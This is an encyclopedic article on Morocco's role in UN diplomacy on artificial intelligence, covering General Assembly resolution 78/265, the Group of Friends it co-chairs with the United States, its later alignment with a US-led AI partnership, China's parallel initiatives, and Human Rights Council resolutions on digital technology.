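# Morocco's role in United Nations diplomacy on artificial intelligence

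## Morocco at the United Nations and the March 2024 resolution on AI

Morocco has played a visible role in the United Nations' work on artificial intelligence (AI) since 2019. It was an early sponsor of the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, adopted in March 2024. Morocco and the United States co-chair an informal group of states on AI for development. Morocco is also one of the handful of countries that draft the Human Rights Council's resolutions on digital technology.

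All 193 UN member states sit in the General Assembly, whose resolutions on subjects such as AI are non-binding recommendations. A state can sponsor a draft by adding its name at any time from its submission until its adoption. The Assembly adopts a text without a vote when no state asks for one. This means that no state formally objected, though some may still disagree with parts of the text.

Omar Hilale, Morocco's Permanent Representative (ambassador) in New York, speaks for the country in the General Assembly. A second Permanent Representative heads the mission in Geneva, where the Human Rights Council meets. Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni spoke on AI as digital minister until 19 October 2026, when she handed over to Ahmed Rahhou (Hespress, *رحو يتولى قيادة وزارة الذكاء الاصطناعي*, 2026).

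Morocco's first aim at the UN is recognition of its claim to Western Sahara, a disputed territory most of which it controls. In May 2026 Hilale argued that the UN's decolonization committee should drop the question, according to Morocco World News' *Hilale Says Sahara Issue No Longer Belongs on UN Decolonization Committee Agenda* (2026). In November he told the Assembly that the Sahara would stay Moroccan until the end of time, according to Le Matin's *Omar Hilale devant l'AG de l'ONU* (2026). The United States has recognized the Moroccan claim since December 2020, so good relations with Washington matter a great deal to Morocco. Its standing in Africa matters a great deal too. Hilale spoke for the African Group in the Assembly in June 2026, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *ONU : Omar Hilale relaie les priorités africaines lors du 80e anniversaire* (2026). He also chairs the UN's Peacebuilding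 Commission, and *Omar Hilale : « le Maroc, trait d’union entre l’ONU et l’UA »* (Moutawakil, 2026) presents that post as making Morocco a link between the UN and the African Union. Morocco is also seeking a non-permanent seat on the Security Council, according to *Ex-UN Official to MWN* (Faouzi, 2026). The AI resolution suited several of these aims because Washington wanted it and it promised help to developing countries.

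### From draft to adoption

The idea for the resolution came from the United States. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI directed the government to lead efforts towards an international framework, and the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" in the resolution's title comes from that order, according to *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), a commentary published for the American Society of International Law. Earlier agreements on AI had mostly come from small groups such as the G7 and the OECD. The Biden administration turned to the UN partly in response to criticism that these groups left out developing nations, according to Data Center Knowledge's *United Nations Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution To Safely Develop AI* (2024).

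American diplomats then negotiated for about three months, in more than 40 hours of sessions, though Sullivan (2024), in *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, put it at nearly four months. A senior US official, speaking anonymously, told reporters that there had been "lots of heated conversations" with Russia and China, among others, and that the Americans had accepted most of the edits suggested by Russia, China and Cuba, but did not say which ones. China's support mattered most. The US ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, had worked since December to get its signature, according to Axios' *Scoop*, and she got it before the text reached the Assembly.

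More than 120 countries had some contact with the American team during these months. The resolution ended up with almost the same number of sponsors, but the two groups were not identical. Cuba, for example, commented on the draft but never sponsored it.

Developing countries obtained some changes. Diplomats told Axios of new language on the threat that AI poses to jobs, and on basic infrastructure such as electricity and broadband as a condition for fair access. Paragraph 6(q) of the resolution, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), encourages research on how AI affects labour markets and support for workers whom it harms, especially in the least developed countries. The resolution does not contain the words "electricity" or "broadband". Paragraph 4(b) refers to "digital infrastructure connectivity", and 4(c) refers to "major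 structural impediments", a phrase that a delegate could read as including power cuts. Perhaps the diplomats were paraphrasing, or perhaps the plainer words were cut before the UN circulated the draft on 11 March.

The Assembly took up the draft on 21 March 2024, at the end of a morning spent mostly on the International Day for the Elimination of Racial Discrimination. The official record, the United Nations' *63rd plenary meeting* (2024), shows that the process was brief. Thomas-Greenfield introduced the text, and a secretariat official read out the names of new sponsors. The Assembly's president, Dennis Francis of Trinidad and Tobago, then asked whether he could assume that the Assembly wished to adopt the draft. Nobody objected, and it became resolution 78/265.

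A few minutes later, Mexico's delegate tried to explain her country's position on the text. Francis refused her the floor because the Assembly had already moved to another agenda item, and she stated for the record that she had asked in time. Mexico had not sponsored the resolution, and the explanation it wanted to give is missing from the record, so the adoption by consensus reveals little about what Mexico thought of the text.

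### What the resolution asks for

The resolution has a long preamble and 13 operative paragraphs, in which the Assembly decides, asks or encourages something. The preamble defines "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems as those that are human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive and responsible, and that respect human rights and international law, preserve privacy and serve sustainable development. The definition covers the whole life of a system, from pre-design through testing and sale to decommissioning. It contains no test or threshold for any of the qualities it lists, so two governments with very different ideas of an "ethical" system can both claim to be following it.

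The definition also limits the resolution to "the non-military domain", which excludes weapons, targeting and military intelligence. Thomas-Greenfield told the Assembly that she hoped the talks would serve as a model for later ones on military AI. The United States was then collecting signatures for a separate political declaration on that subject, which 54 countries had backed by the time *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* appeared.

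Paragraph 1 is a single line in which the Assembly "resolves to bridge" the AI divide and other digital divides, between countries and within them. The AI divide is the gap in access to AI and in the ability to build and govern it. Paragraph 4 is where the Assembly turns this into requests. It calls on states to help developing countries with, among other things:

- training and digital literacy, which UN documents file under "capacity building";
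- connectivity, data and computing power;
- money for research, and technical and financial assistance more generally;
- technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms".

Paragraph 4 is the most important part of the text for a country such as Morocco, but it is weakly worded and specifies no donor, sum or deadline. Its phrase about technology transfer has been disputed in earlier UN negotiations because developing countries want transfer and the countries that own the technology want to keep control of it. Thomas-Greenfield said from the podium that the United States takes "mutually agreed terms" to mean a voluntary basis. At least as Washington understands it, paragraph 4 puts no pressure on an American company that prefers to share nothing.

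Paragraph 5 has the strongest wording in the resolution. The Assembly "calls upon" all states, which diplomats treat as a firmer request than "encourages", to refrain from or stop using AI systems that cannot be run "in compliance with international human rights law" or that put human rights at undue risk. It adds that the rights people have offline also apply online and throughout the life cycle of an AI system. But the paragraph does not name any forbidden uses, such as social scoring or face recognition in public places, and it leaves each government to judge its own systems. China could therefore sponsor the resolution without admitting that any system it runs falls under paragraph 5.

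Paragraph 6 is the longest, with 17 lettered items, and uses the weaker verb "encourages". It contains most of the safeguards familiar from national AI policy. Developers should test systems and reduce their risks before deployment, and users and outside parties should have a way to report vulnerabilities, misuse and incidents afterwards. Watermarks or labels should help people recognize AI-generated content, "where technically feasible and appropriate". Other items cover biased training data, privacy, copyright, human oversight of automated decisions, and the protection of smaller languages in large language models. The Assembly leaves regulation to national governments, each according to its own priorities, and asks only that their approaches be compatible across borders.

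The remaining paragraphs cover data governance, fair competition and UN agencies, whose work on AI must stay within their existing mandates and resources. The Assembly also looks ahead to the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation that member states were then negotiating.

The resolution only sets goals and principles. According to the legal commentary *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution*, it creates no rules, starts no process for drafting a binding agreement, and proposes no form of international governance for AI. Data Center Knowledge adds that states that ignore it face no enforcement. Other institutions went further in May 2024, when the Council of Europe adopted the first binding international treaty on AI and the European Union gave final approval to its AI Act. The same legal commentary credits the resolution with two things those measures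 lack, wide support and a consistent link between AI and development. In July, the Assembly adopted a second resolution on AI, sponsored by China, which addressed capacity building in developing countries.

### Counting the sponsors

The draft of 11 March has 55 sponsors. On 21 March the secretariat read out a list of 71 sponsors, but three of them, Djibouti, North Macedonia and Sierra Leone, were already on the draft. That makes 123 sponsors in total, so 70 of the 193 member states did not sign.

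The resolution's 123 sponsors include the United States, so the Americans had 122 partners. Most published figures are slightly wrong. Fortune (2024) wrote that the United States spearheaded the text and that 123 countries co-sponsored it, and DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024) lists China "and 122 other countries" beside the Americans. Both sentences suggest a total of 124 sponsors. A Moroccan account, Barlaman Today's *Morocco, USA Launch Group of Friends on AI for Sustainable Development* (2024), has Morocco and the United States sponsoring first and 123 states joining after them, which, read literally, makes 125. The safest wording is "more than 120 other Member States", from the UN's own news report, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (Mishra, 2024).

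GZERO Media's *The UN's AI resolution* makes a more serious error by counting Russia among 123 supporters. Russia is on neither list. Like Cuba, it let the text pass without asking for a vote, which is a much smaller step than signing. The two lists are a more reliable guide to a government's position than press reports, where "supported" can mean either signing the text or letting it pass.

Signing was also easy. In the ten days before adoption, 68 states added their names, including Algeria, Morocco's neighbour and its main opponent over Western Sahara. Morocco had signed earlier, in a smaller group that included nine other African states: Cabo Verde, Côte d'Ivoire, Djibouti, Equatorial Guinea, Kenya, Liberia, Sierra Leone, South Africa and Zambia.

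### The "main co-sponsor" claim

Moroccan accounts give the country a much larger role than those nine. A report carried by allAfrica in March 2024 describes Morocco as "the main co-sponsor", chosen by the United States, and the Moroccan embassy in Washington used "primary co-sponsor" in the Moroccan foreign ministry's *US-Morocco UN Resolution* (2024). Both present the role as proof of the partnership between Rabat and Washington. After the adoption, Hilale called Morocco the "main sponsor", according to Alalam24's *The United Nations General Assembly Adopts Historic Resolution on Artificial Intelligence*.

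The best evidence for the claim is a press appearance at UN headquarters on 14 March 2024, a week before the adoption. Thomas-Greenfield presented the draft with ambassadors from some 40 states standing around her. Hilale also spoke, and allAfrica reports that none of the other ambassadors did. Sources outside Morocco support this. The footage notes in the United Nations' *UN / Artificial Intelligence* (2024) include soundbites only from Thomas-Greenfield and Hilale, and Africanews' *Countries submit draft resolution on AI use to UN General Assembly* (2024) quotes the same two. Hilale asked for AI that narrows the gaps between rich and poor countries, "and not an AI that pushes us further apart". He also warned of malicious uses that could threaten peace and security.

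The event's organizers chose Morocco from dozens of sponsors, including Japan, India, Kenya and the United Kingdom. The choice was a distinction, and it is consistent with Hilale's account of the preceding months. According to allAfrica, he thanked the United States for involving Morocco "from its conception" and said that Morocco had pressed the point about divides during the negotiations. Even in this account, he treated the initiative as American, congratulating the United States on it.

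Morocco has no special place in the formal record. The draft lists 55 countries alphabetically, with Morocco thirty-fifth, between Montenegro and the Netherlands. The joint statement of 14 March names the United States first and then follows the same order, both in the version published by the European Union's diplomatic service, EEAS's *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), and on the UN's page for the event, the United Nations' *Linda Thomas-Greenfield (USA) on the resolution on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The UN page also gives the ambassador's count of those present as 40, while the Moroccan account gives "more than fifty".

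A week later, Thomas-Greenfield alone introduced the draft in the Assembly. In her speech, she acknowledged the United Kingdom, India and Japan for earlier work on AI elsewhere but did not mention Morocco. Hilale did not speak on the item.

On the same morning, Italy introduced a draft resolution creating an international day against transnational organized crime. Its ambassador said that he was speaking for the "main sponsors", listed all nine, including Morocco, and called them a core group, the UN's term for the few states that draft a text and run its negotiation. Diplomats in the Assembly do therefore use "main sponsor" when a country has earned the title, but Morocco did not have it for the AI resolution, which came up within the same hour.

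After the adoption, Sullivan and Vice-President Harris (2024), in *Statement from Vice President Harris on the UN General Assembly Resolution*, also described the resolution as "proposed by the United States". Neither statement mentions Morocco. The North Africa Post's *Washington-Rabat co-sponsored UN Resolution on AI*, reporting Harris's words, said that Morocco and the United States had "initially sponsored" the text, but that phrase is the newspaper's addition. It may be true in some narrow sense, since the draft does not show the order in which the 55 sponsors signed. The UN's news service and the American legal commentary both describe the resolution as led by the United States.

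None of the UN records, American statements or legal commentary on the resolution contains evidence that Morocco helped draft it, such as a proposed paragraph, an amendment or a session chaired by a Moroccan diplomat. Negotiations of this kind happen behind closed doors and leave few papers, so the lack of evidence does not prove that Morocco contributed nothing. Hilale's statement that his delegation argued for bridging the divides is quite believable. But many developing countries wanted that, and Thomas-Greenfield promised it herself at the same press appearance, so its inclusion in paragraph 1 does not show who proposed it.

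"Main co-sponsor" is therefore Morocco's own description, while the documents support "early sponsor". The Americans had good reason to put an African and Arab ambassador before the cameras, given the complaint that rich countries dominated AI diplomacy, and Morocco had good reason to accept. American officials did acknowledge Morocco's role when the two countries ran something together. In December 2024, Secretary of State Antony Blinken told the Security Council that "the U.S. and Morocco" had set up a group on AI at the UN, as quoted in Assahifa's *Blinken Commends Partnership with Morocco in Artificial Intelligence*.

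## The Group of Friends that Morocco chairs with the United States

Morocco and the United States founded the Group of Friends on Artificial Intelligence for Sustainable Development three months after the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI. Morocco's role in the group is better established than its role in the resolution, because the United States has acknowledged it as a co-founder.

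At the UN, a group of friends is an informal, voluntary group of member states that meets to discuss one subject. It cannot adopt resolutions, spend UN money or bind its members, but it can invite speakers and let diplomats compare positions before a negotiation. Some groups also make joint statements. When the General Assembly debated mass atrocities in July 2024, Croatia's delegate spoke for the Group of Friends of the Responsibility to Protect, and Venezuela's spoke for another group that distrusts the idea, according to the United Nations' *Worried about Increasing Extreme Violence Worldwide*. There is no known joint statement by the AI group.

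### Launch, aims and members

Hilale and Thomas-Greenfield launched the group at the US mission in New York on Friday 21 June 2024. The date comes from reports published the next day, including *Morocco, US Launch ‘Friends of AI for Sustainable Development’ Group at UN* (Rahhou, 2024). Some reports put the launch in July, including Barlaman Today's *U.S., Morocco Launch UN AI Group to Promote Global Innovation* (2024), but they were published in December and are probably wrong.

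Hilale wanted the group to be a platform where countries could work together on digital matters, particularly AI, according to The North Africa Post's *Morocco, U.S. launch in New York Group of Friends on Artificial Intelligence*. He said that AI could speed up progress towards the UN's Sustainable Development Goals for 2030. Thomas-Greenfield listed hunger, poverty, gender equality, economic growth and climate change, and spoke of "rights-respecting AI systems", which echoed the March resolution. Neither ambassador set a verifiable target, and the account by the Embassy of Morocco in the United States, *Morocco and the U.S. Launch a Group of Friends on Artificial Intelligence*, contains no work programme or budget.

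Hilale promised that Morocco would take on one specific task, encouraging developing countries to take an active part so that the group would have "a balanced approach to AI". Two weeks earlier, Morocco had hosted a forum in Rabat that it described as Africa's first high-level meeting on AI. Hilale presented the forum as Africa's entry into a discussion that had so far taken place at the G7, the G20 and the AI safety summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul.

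UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) promised "institutional support". The two agencies co-chair the UN system's internal working group on AI. It is not clear whether the promise included money or staff. At the Group of Friends' meeting in June 2026, the support consisted of briefings by the agencies' New York directors.

Outsiders cannot say with confidence how many members the group has. It had more than 70 in December 2024, according to The North Africa Post's *Security Council*, but the same newspaper called it a group of "60+ member states" in June 2026. Both figures could be true of a group of 75, but few people would describe a group that size as "60+". Some states may have left, or one of the figures may count only those who attended a meeting. Neither co-chair appears to have published a list of members. Without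 one, outsiders also cannot tell how many developing countries Morocco brought in.

### The known meetings

The first known meeting after the launch was an event on AI and development in Africa, held at UN headquarters in the second half of 2024. MAP, Morocco's state news agency, covered it at length. The main speaker was Seghrouchni, who was not yet a minister and ran Ai Movement, a research centre at Mohammed VI Polytechnic University. She called for investment in infrastructure, better data, training and research, and for an African strategy on governing AI.

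Seghrouchni also told the meeting that AI could add up to $1.5 trillion to the African economy, or 6% of the continent's GDP. These figures are inconsistent. *Global collaboration for inclusive and equitable artificial intelligence* (2025), a brief from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, includes a comparison that implies African GDP is roughly $3 trillion, so $1.5 trillion would be about half of it.

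Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, spoke at the same event. Her center hosts the African Observatory on Responsible AI, and she described the observatory's work collecting data and proposing policies. This seems to be the group's only known contact with the observatory. Majda Moutchou spoke for the Moroccan mission and Chris Lu for the US mission.

The only reported result was that delegates welcomed the Rabat Consensus, a declaration the forum in Rabat had adopted in June. It calls for a common framework for inclusive AI governance, the use of AI in public services, and ethical development based on human rights. Neither MAP nor The North Africa Post's *AI & sustainable development in Africa* reported any pledge, decision or follow-up. Seghrouchni had said the meeting was meant to make the Rabat Consensus better known, and it did at least bring the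 declaration to the attention of delegates in New York.

The next publicly documented meeting took place on 12 June 2026. H24info's *ONU* (2026), a report based on MAP, confirms the date. The meeting was about the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting open to all member states that was due to start in Geneva on 6 July. The Dialogue's two chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, briefed the delegations on the agenda, according to The North Africa Post's *Morocco’s Hilale Co-Chairs UN High-Level Meeting on AI* (2026). Groups of friends exist for this kind of work, and small missions with nobody assigned to AI may well have found the briefing useful. Again, there is no sign of an agreed position or a proposal that members took to Geneva.

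### "Exclusive clubs"

Hilale opened the June meeting with his fullest public argument about who should govern AI. He called the Geneva Dialogue "a test of the multilateral system's capacity" to govern AI. If it failed, he warned, the rules would "continue to be written within exclusive clubs". He said most of humanity had no part in writing them. He asked for a framework made with all countries, including those of Africa, where 60% of people are under 25.

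He supported this with figures from UNCTAD. Only seven developed countries, he said, take part in all the major international initiatives on AI governance, while 118 countries take part in none. UNCTAD did publish the second number, in its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025), and credited it to the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. The count covers seven initiatives:

- the OECD's recommendation on AI (2019);
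- the G20's AI principles (2019);
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2023);
- the G7's Hiroshima Process, a code of conduct for advanced AI (2023);
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023);
- the Seoul Declaration (2024);
- the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, human rights and democracy (2024).

Only the last of these is legally binding. The others are principles, declarations and a voluntary code, so "rules" is a loose term for most of what the clubs have written.

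The seven countries in all seven initiatives are presumably the members of the G7, which UNCTAD says led most of this work. If so, taking part must not have required a signature, because UNCTAD's list of signatories to the Council of Europe treaty as of September 2024 does not include Canada or Japan.

The count in UNCTAD's June 2025 brief covers only initiatives outside the United Nations, a qualification that Hilale left out, at least in the published reports of his speech. It therefore omits UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and both of the General Assembly's 2024 resolutions on AI. If the 118 countries are all UN members, only 75 members belong to any of the seven initiatives, and the March 2024 resolution had 123 sponsors. At least 48 of the "absent" countries must therefore have sponsored that resolution, which Morocco counts among its own achievements. iAfrica's *Morocco's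 UN envoy calls for inclusive global AI governance* also leaves out the qualification, describing the 118 as missing from the forums shaping the rules without specifying which forums.

Another of Hilale's figures was either wrong or misreported. He reportedly said that 100 companies account for 40% of research spending on AI. According to eTrade for all, UNCTAD found that 100 companies account for 40% of all private investment in research and development worldwide. His forecast of a $4.8 trillion AI market by 2033 matches the headline of UNCTAD's announcement on eTrade for all, *AI's $4.8 trillion future*.

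These points don't refute the argument. Developing countries had little say in the G7's code or the OECD's principles, and a seat in the General Assembly gives a government no influence over a text written elsewhere. But it is an odd argument for Morocco to make while co-chairing the group with the United States, which belongs to the G7 and signed the Council of Europe treaty.

### Washington changes course

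The partnership was warmest in December 2024, when Blinken praised the group while chairing a Security Council meeting on AI and international security. He said it was "open to all member states" and that experts from every region were using it to share best practices for adopting AI. "Now, that's real progress," he said. This was a passing remark in a speech about American policy, but Moroccan media reported it as praise for Morocco. It was also a rare instance of a senior American official giving Morocco equal credit.

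Donald Trump took office a month later. At an AI summit in Paris in early 2025, Vice-President J.D. Vance tried to move the discussion "from safety to opportunity", MeriTalk reported, and the United States did not sign the summit's declaration. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, speaking at the next summit, in February 2026, on the "rejection of global governance for the pursuit of real AI sovereignty". In June 2026, Hilale told the group that the world needed a framework made by everyone.

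The disagreement extends to the group's purpose, which is to speed up progress on the Sustainable Development Goals. The United States no longer wants to reaffirm those goals. In 2025 the American delegate in the Assembly dissociated the United States from an entire resolution, partly because it reaffirmed the 2030 Agenda, the agreement that contains the goals, according to a United Nations summary of the meeting.

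It is unclear how much co-chairing the United States still does. In its report on the June 2026 meeting, The North Africa Post described Hilale and "his U.S. counterpart" as the current chairs but did not name the counterpart, quote any American or list one among the speakers, though an American diplomat may well have attended. Earlier, Thomas-Greenfield hosted the launch and spoke there, and Lu spoke at the Africa event, but Blinken's remark of December 2024 seems to be the last public contribution by an American. There is no report that the United States has resigned as co-chair. Keeping the title takes no effort, and Morocco has good reason not to raise the matter.

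### The AI Opportunity Partnership

The Trump administration has meanwhile built its own coalition. On 25 June 2026, less than two weeks after Hilale's speech, the State Department presented a joint statement on AI at a Washington summit of Pax Silica, its partnership on supply chains for chips, minerals and energy. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state in charge, said governments should approach AI through "the lens of opportunity" and not mainly through restriction. He described Pax Silica as "not another international bureaucracy", according to Prokerala's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026). At the time, 35 countries had endorsed the statement and 24 belonged to the partnership, according to *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (IANS, 2026). Deccan Chronicle's *India Among 35 Nations In US-Led Push For Trusted Ai Supply Chains* (2026) reported that India was among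 the 35.

Morocco joined the US-led AI Opportunity Partnership in September, during the General Assembly's annual week of leaders' speeches, along with 18 other states that included Austria, Malaysia, Mauritius and Vietnam. The State Department announced the new members on 1 October and put the total at 54. *Morocco Joins US-Led AI Opportunity Partnership Amid Washington-Beijing Tech Rivalry* (Faouzi, 2026) quotes the department as writing, "19 more countries just aligned with the American tech stack." The article includes a photograph of Hilale with representatives of other countries endorsing the partnership.

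The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, as published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is milder than the announcement and mentions neither the United States nor Pax Silica. Its signatories support "pro-growth" regulation, plan to cooperate on energy, minerals and semiconductors, and will "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack", meaning the chips, networks and software that AI runs on. They also hope to attract private money for data centres and to widen access to computing power. Nearly all of these commitments are wishes or intentions. The statement does not mention the United Nations, developing countries or human rights.

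Morocco can defend its endorsement. The statement creates no rules and does not prevent a signatory from working for universal ones at the UN. A country that wants data centres and computing power may reasonably expect more of them from American companies than from a UN dialogue. Morocco's interest in good relations with Washington also goes well beyond AI.

Even so, the endorsement weakens Hilale's case. The statement takes a position on how governments should regulate AI, a question he wanted all countries to settle together. Morocco joined three months after the launch, so it endorsed a finished text. Most of the UN's 193 members, including China, have not endorsed it. By the standard of his June speech, Morocco has joined another club, though a fairly large one.

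### China's resolution and China's group

China has made an offer to the same developing countries. On 25 June 2024, four days after the launch at the US mission, the UN issued China's draft resolution on AI capacity building. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 1 July as resolution 78/311.

The UN General Assembly's record of the draft resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), lists 28 original sponsors, including China, Algeria and Zambia. Morocco and the United States are among the 115 states that added their names later. In March, by contrast, Morocco had signed the American draft early, while Algeria and China joined in the final days. Each government backed both texts, and the order of signing is a fair guide to which one it felt closer to.

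The resolutions overlap considerably. Both resolve to bridge the AI divide, and the Chinese one also refers to transferring technology "on mutually agreed terms" (Digital Watch, *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI*). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called them complementary and thanked the United States for its help, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. The Chinese text also calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment", and Fu used the occasion to attack planned American limits on investment in Chinese AI. He wanted the UN to be at the centre of AI governance because it was the "most representative and most inclusive international forum". On that point, Hilale's speech of June 2026 is much closer to Fu's position than to anything the Trump administration has said.

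China then founded the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building with Zambia. It first met on 3 December 2024, according to the United Nations' *The first meeting of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation* (2024). Like the group led by Morocco and the United States, it is informal, but there is more evidence of its activity. By May 2026 it had held four open meetings and three workshops in China, which drew nearly 200 representatives of member states, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Another workshop, for Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, was due at the end of that month with the UN's economic and social department. These are China's own figures, and they don't measure what participants learned, but the group led by Morocco and the United States has reported no training. China's group also attracts senior UN officials such as Amandeep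 Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy on technology, who spoke at its meeting on 5 May 2026, according to Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026).

It is not known whether Morocco belongs to the Chinese group. More than 80 countries attended the first meeting, and China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation* named nine of them, including Egypt and Ethiopia but not Morocco. The China Association for Science and Technology's *AI capacity-building event hosted by China and Zambia at UN* (2025), which covered a May 2025 event, named six of more than 70 countries, and Morocco was not among them. Because so few names were published, Morocco's absence is only weak evidence that it is not a member. The United States, its co-chair, attended the first meeting, so Morocco had no need to stay away out of loyalty.

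## AI and digital technology at the Human Rights Council

Morocco's longest-running work on AI at the UN takes place in Geneva, at the Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected states. Since 2019 Morocco has belonged to the core group that drafts the Council's resolutions on "New and emerging digital technologies and human rights". South Korea leads the group, and the other members are Austria, Brazil, Denmark and Singapore. Unlike the Group of Friends in New York, a core group writes texts for the Council to adopt, and the Council can use these texts to assign work to the UN human rights office.

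A core group prepares a draft, discusses it with other states in informal meetings, settles the hardest points privately and submits a revised version. It also collects sponsors and usually returns with a new text a few years later. This can take diplomats a lot of time. Norway needed 12 informal sessions to get agreement on one resolution in 2025, according to ISHR's *HRC58* (2025). Members of a core group don't need a seat on the Council, and neither Morocco nor Singapore had one when the second resolution in this series came to a vote in July 2021.

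### When Morocco joined

The series began on 8 March 2019 with a joint statement in which Austria, Denmark, Singapore and the Republic of Korea asked the Council to look at new technologies as a whole instead of one at a time. They spoke for 56 other states, which they did not name. Morocco may have been among them, but neither it nor Brazil was one of the leaders yet.

Both had joined by July. A session report by the Universal Rights Group (2019), a think tank that follows the Council, lists all six countries as main sponsors of the first resolution, 41/11. South Korea's ambassador named the same six as the "core group" in September 2021 (Lee (2021), in *HRC48*), and his successor did so in July 2025. Morocco was also a main sponsor of resolutions on corruption and on youth at the July 2019 session, so its mission was familiar with this kind of work.

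The sponsor lists suggest that Morocco gives the group African and Arab representation. The UN Human Rights Council's catalogue lists 53 sponsors on the 2019 draft, including four African states (Ghana, Morocco, Senegal and Tunisia). On the 2023 and 2025 drafts, Morocco is the only African sponsor and the only Arab one, though others may have signed later.

### The first two resolutions

The Human Rights Council adopted resolution 41/11, *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights*, without a vote in 2019. The resolution does not mention AI. In it, the Council asked its Advisory Committee, a body of experts, to report on the opportunities and risks of new technologies, and the UN human rights office to organize a panel discussion. The committee's 2021 report mapped the effects of new technologies on human rights and called for a systematic review of the UN's work on them, according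 to Global Partners Digital's *Guardrails and coordination on AI* (2023).

The second text, resolution 47/23 of July 2021, was more specific about the dangers. In it, the UN Human Rights Council (2021) listed rights that technology could threaten, such as privacy, free expression and peaceful assembly, and criticized internet shutdowns, censorship and unlawful surveillance during the COVID-19 pandemic. The resolution required the UN human rights office to hold two expert consultations and report on both. One covered technical standards, which can affect people's rights long before a product reaches them. The other covered how to apply the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights to technology companies. These principles, which the Council endorsed in 2011, say that companies should avoid harming human rights and deal with any harm they cause. The office submitted the report on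 companies in 2022 and the one on standards in 2023.

This is the only resolution in the series that went to a vote. It passed by 44 to 0, and China, Eritrea and Venezuela abstained.

### The turn to AI in 2023

The core group chose to focus the third text, Resolution 53/29, on AI, according to Global Partners Digital, which submitted written comments and followed the negotiations. The resolution was the first in the series to mention AI explicitly (ECNL's *UN HRC resolutions offer crucial safeguards for civil society* (2023)). Nobody asked for a vote this time, and India thanked the core group for its efforts "to address concerns and achieve consensus" (Pujani (2023), in *General Comments by India on consideration of the Resolution*).

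In the preamble, the UN Human Rights Council (2023) names uses of AI that can put rights at serious risk if they lack safeguards. They include facial recognition, tracking, profiling, realistic synthetic images, predicting people's behaviour and scoring individuals. Paragraph 3 then sets out six matters that need attention throughout the life of an AI system:

- protection from harm, through impact assessments, human oversight, legal responsibility and remedies for victims;
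- protection from discrimination, which includes auditing training data for bias;
- transparency, and explanations of decisions made with AI;
- handling data in line with human rights law;
- stronger national oversight and enforcement;
- research into ways of preventing disinformation and hate speech without restricting free expression.

The Council only "highlights" the importance of these things, a weaker verb than "calls upon". The most disputed passage was about systems that nobody should use. Global Partners Digital and ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression, wanted the Council to recommend a halt to, or a ban on, AI that is incompatible with human rights law. The Council instead stressed that "certain applications of artificial intelligence present an unacceptable risk to human rights", without naming any of them. Global Partners Digital called this a weakened compromise. The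 adopted text lists behavioural prediction and scoring among the uses that need safeguards, though Global Partners Digital took them to be the Council's examples of unacceptable risk.

The General Assembly soon went further, calling in December 2023 and again in its March 2024 resolution on AI for an end to the use of AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. The core group included the December wording in its 2025 text, and the Czech delegate welcomed this when the Council adopted the text.

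Resolution 53/29 required the UN human rights office to map all the work the UN's human rights bodies had done on digital technology, expand its own capacity to advise governments, and continue its work on technology companies, with a report due in mid-2025. Scott Campbell, a senior official of the office, presented the mapping report to the Council in July 2024 (Geneva Centre's *Presentation of OHCHR's Mapping Report on Human Rights* (2024)). The report identified gaps in the UN bodies' work and recommended ways to fill them, according to the summary reprinted in WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 HRC Study Guide* (2025).

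### The 2025 resolution

The core group built its fourth text, resolution 59/11, on that mapping. South Korea's ambassador, Yun Seong Deok, introduced it on 7 July 2025 on behalf of the six main sponsors. He said UN work on the subject suffered from poor coordination, overlaps and contradictions, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Summary record of the 31st meeting* (2025). The resolution therefore provides for regular meetings between the UN bodies concerned. The Council also asked the human rights office to study what human rights law requires of states, and what is expected of companies, across the life cycle of new technologies. The office must also bring governments, companies, academics and civil society together before the Council's sixty-fourth session, due in early 2027.

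The draft had 40 sponsors, and 21 more states joined before adoption, bringing the total to 61. *UN Human Rights Council Adopts ROK-led Resolution* (2025), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, similarly reports "more than 60". China joined the consensus but complained that the rules for non-governmental organizations at the planned meeting were unclear and that the text contained language that states had not agreed on.

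The UN put the cost of the new work at $107,200, but even that was not certain to be available because the UN was short of cash. Three weeks earlier, the High Commissioner for Human Rights had warned that his office could not carry out some of the work the Council had ordered in 2025 or 2026, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Concludes Fifty-Ninth Regular Session after Adopting 25 Resolutions* (2025).

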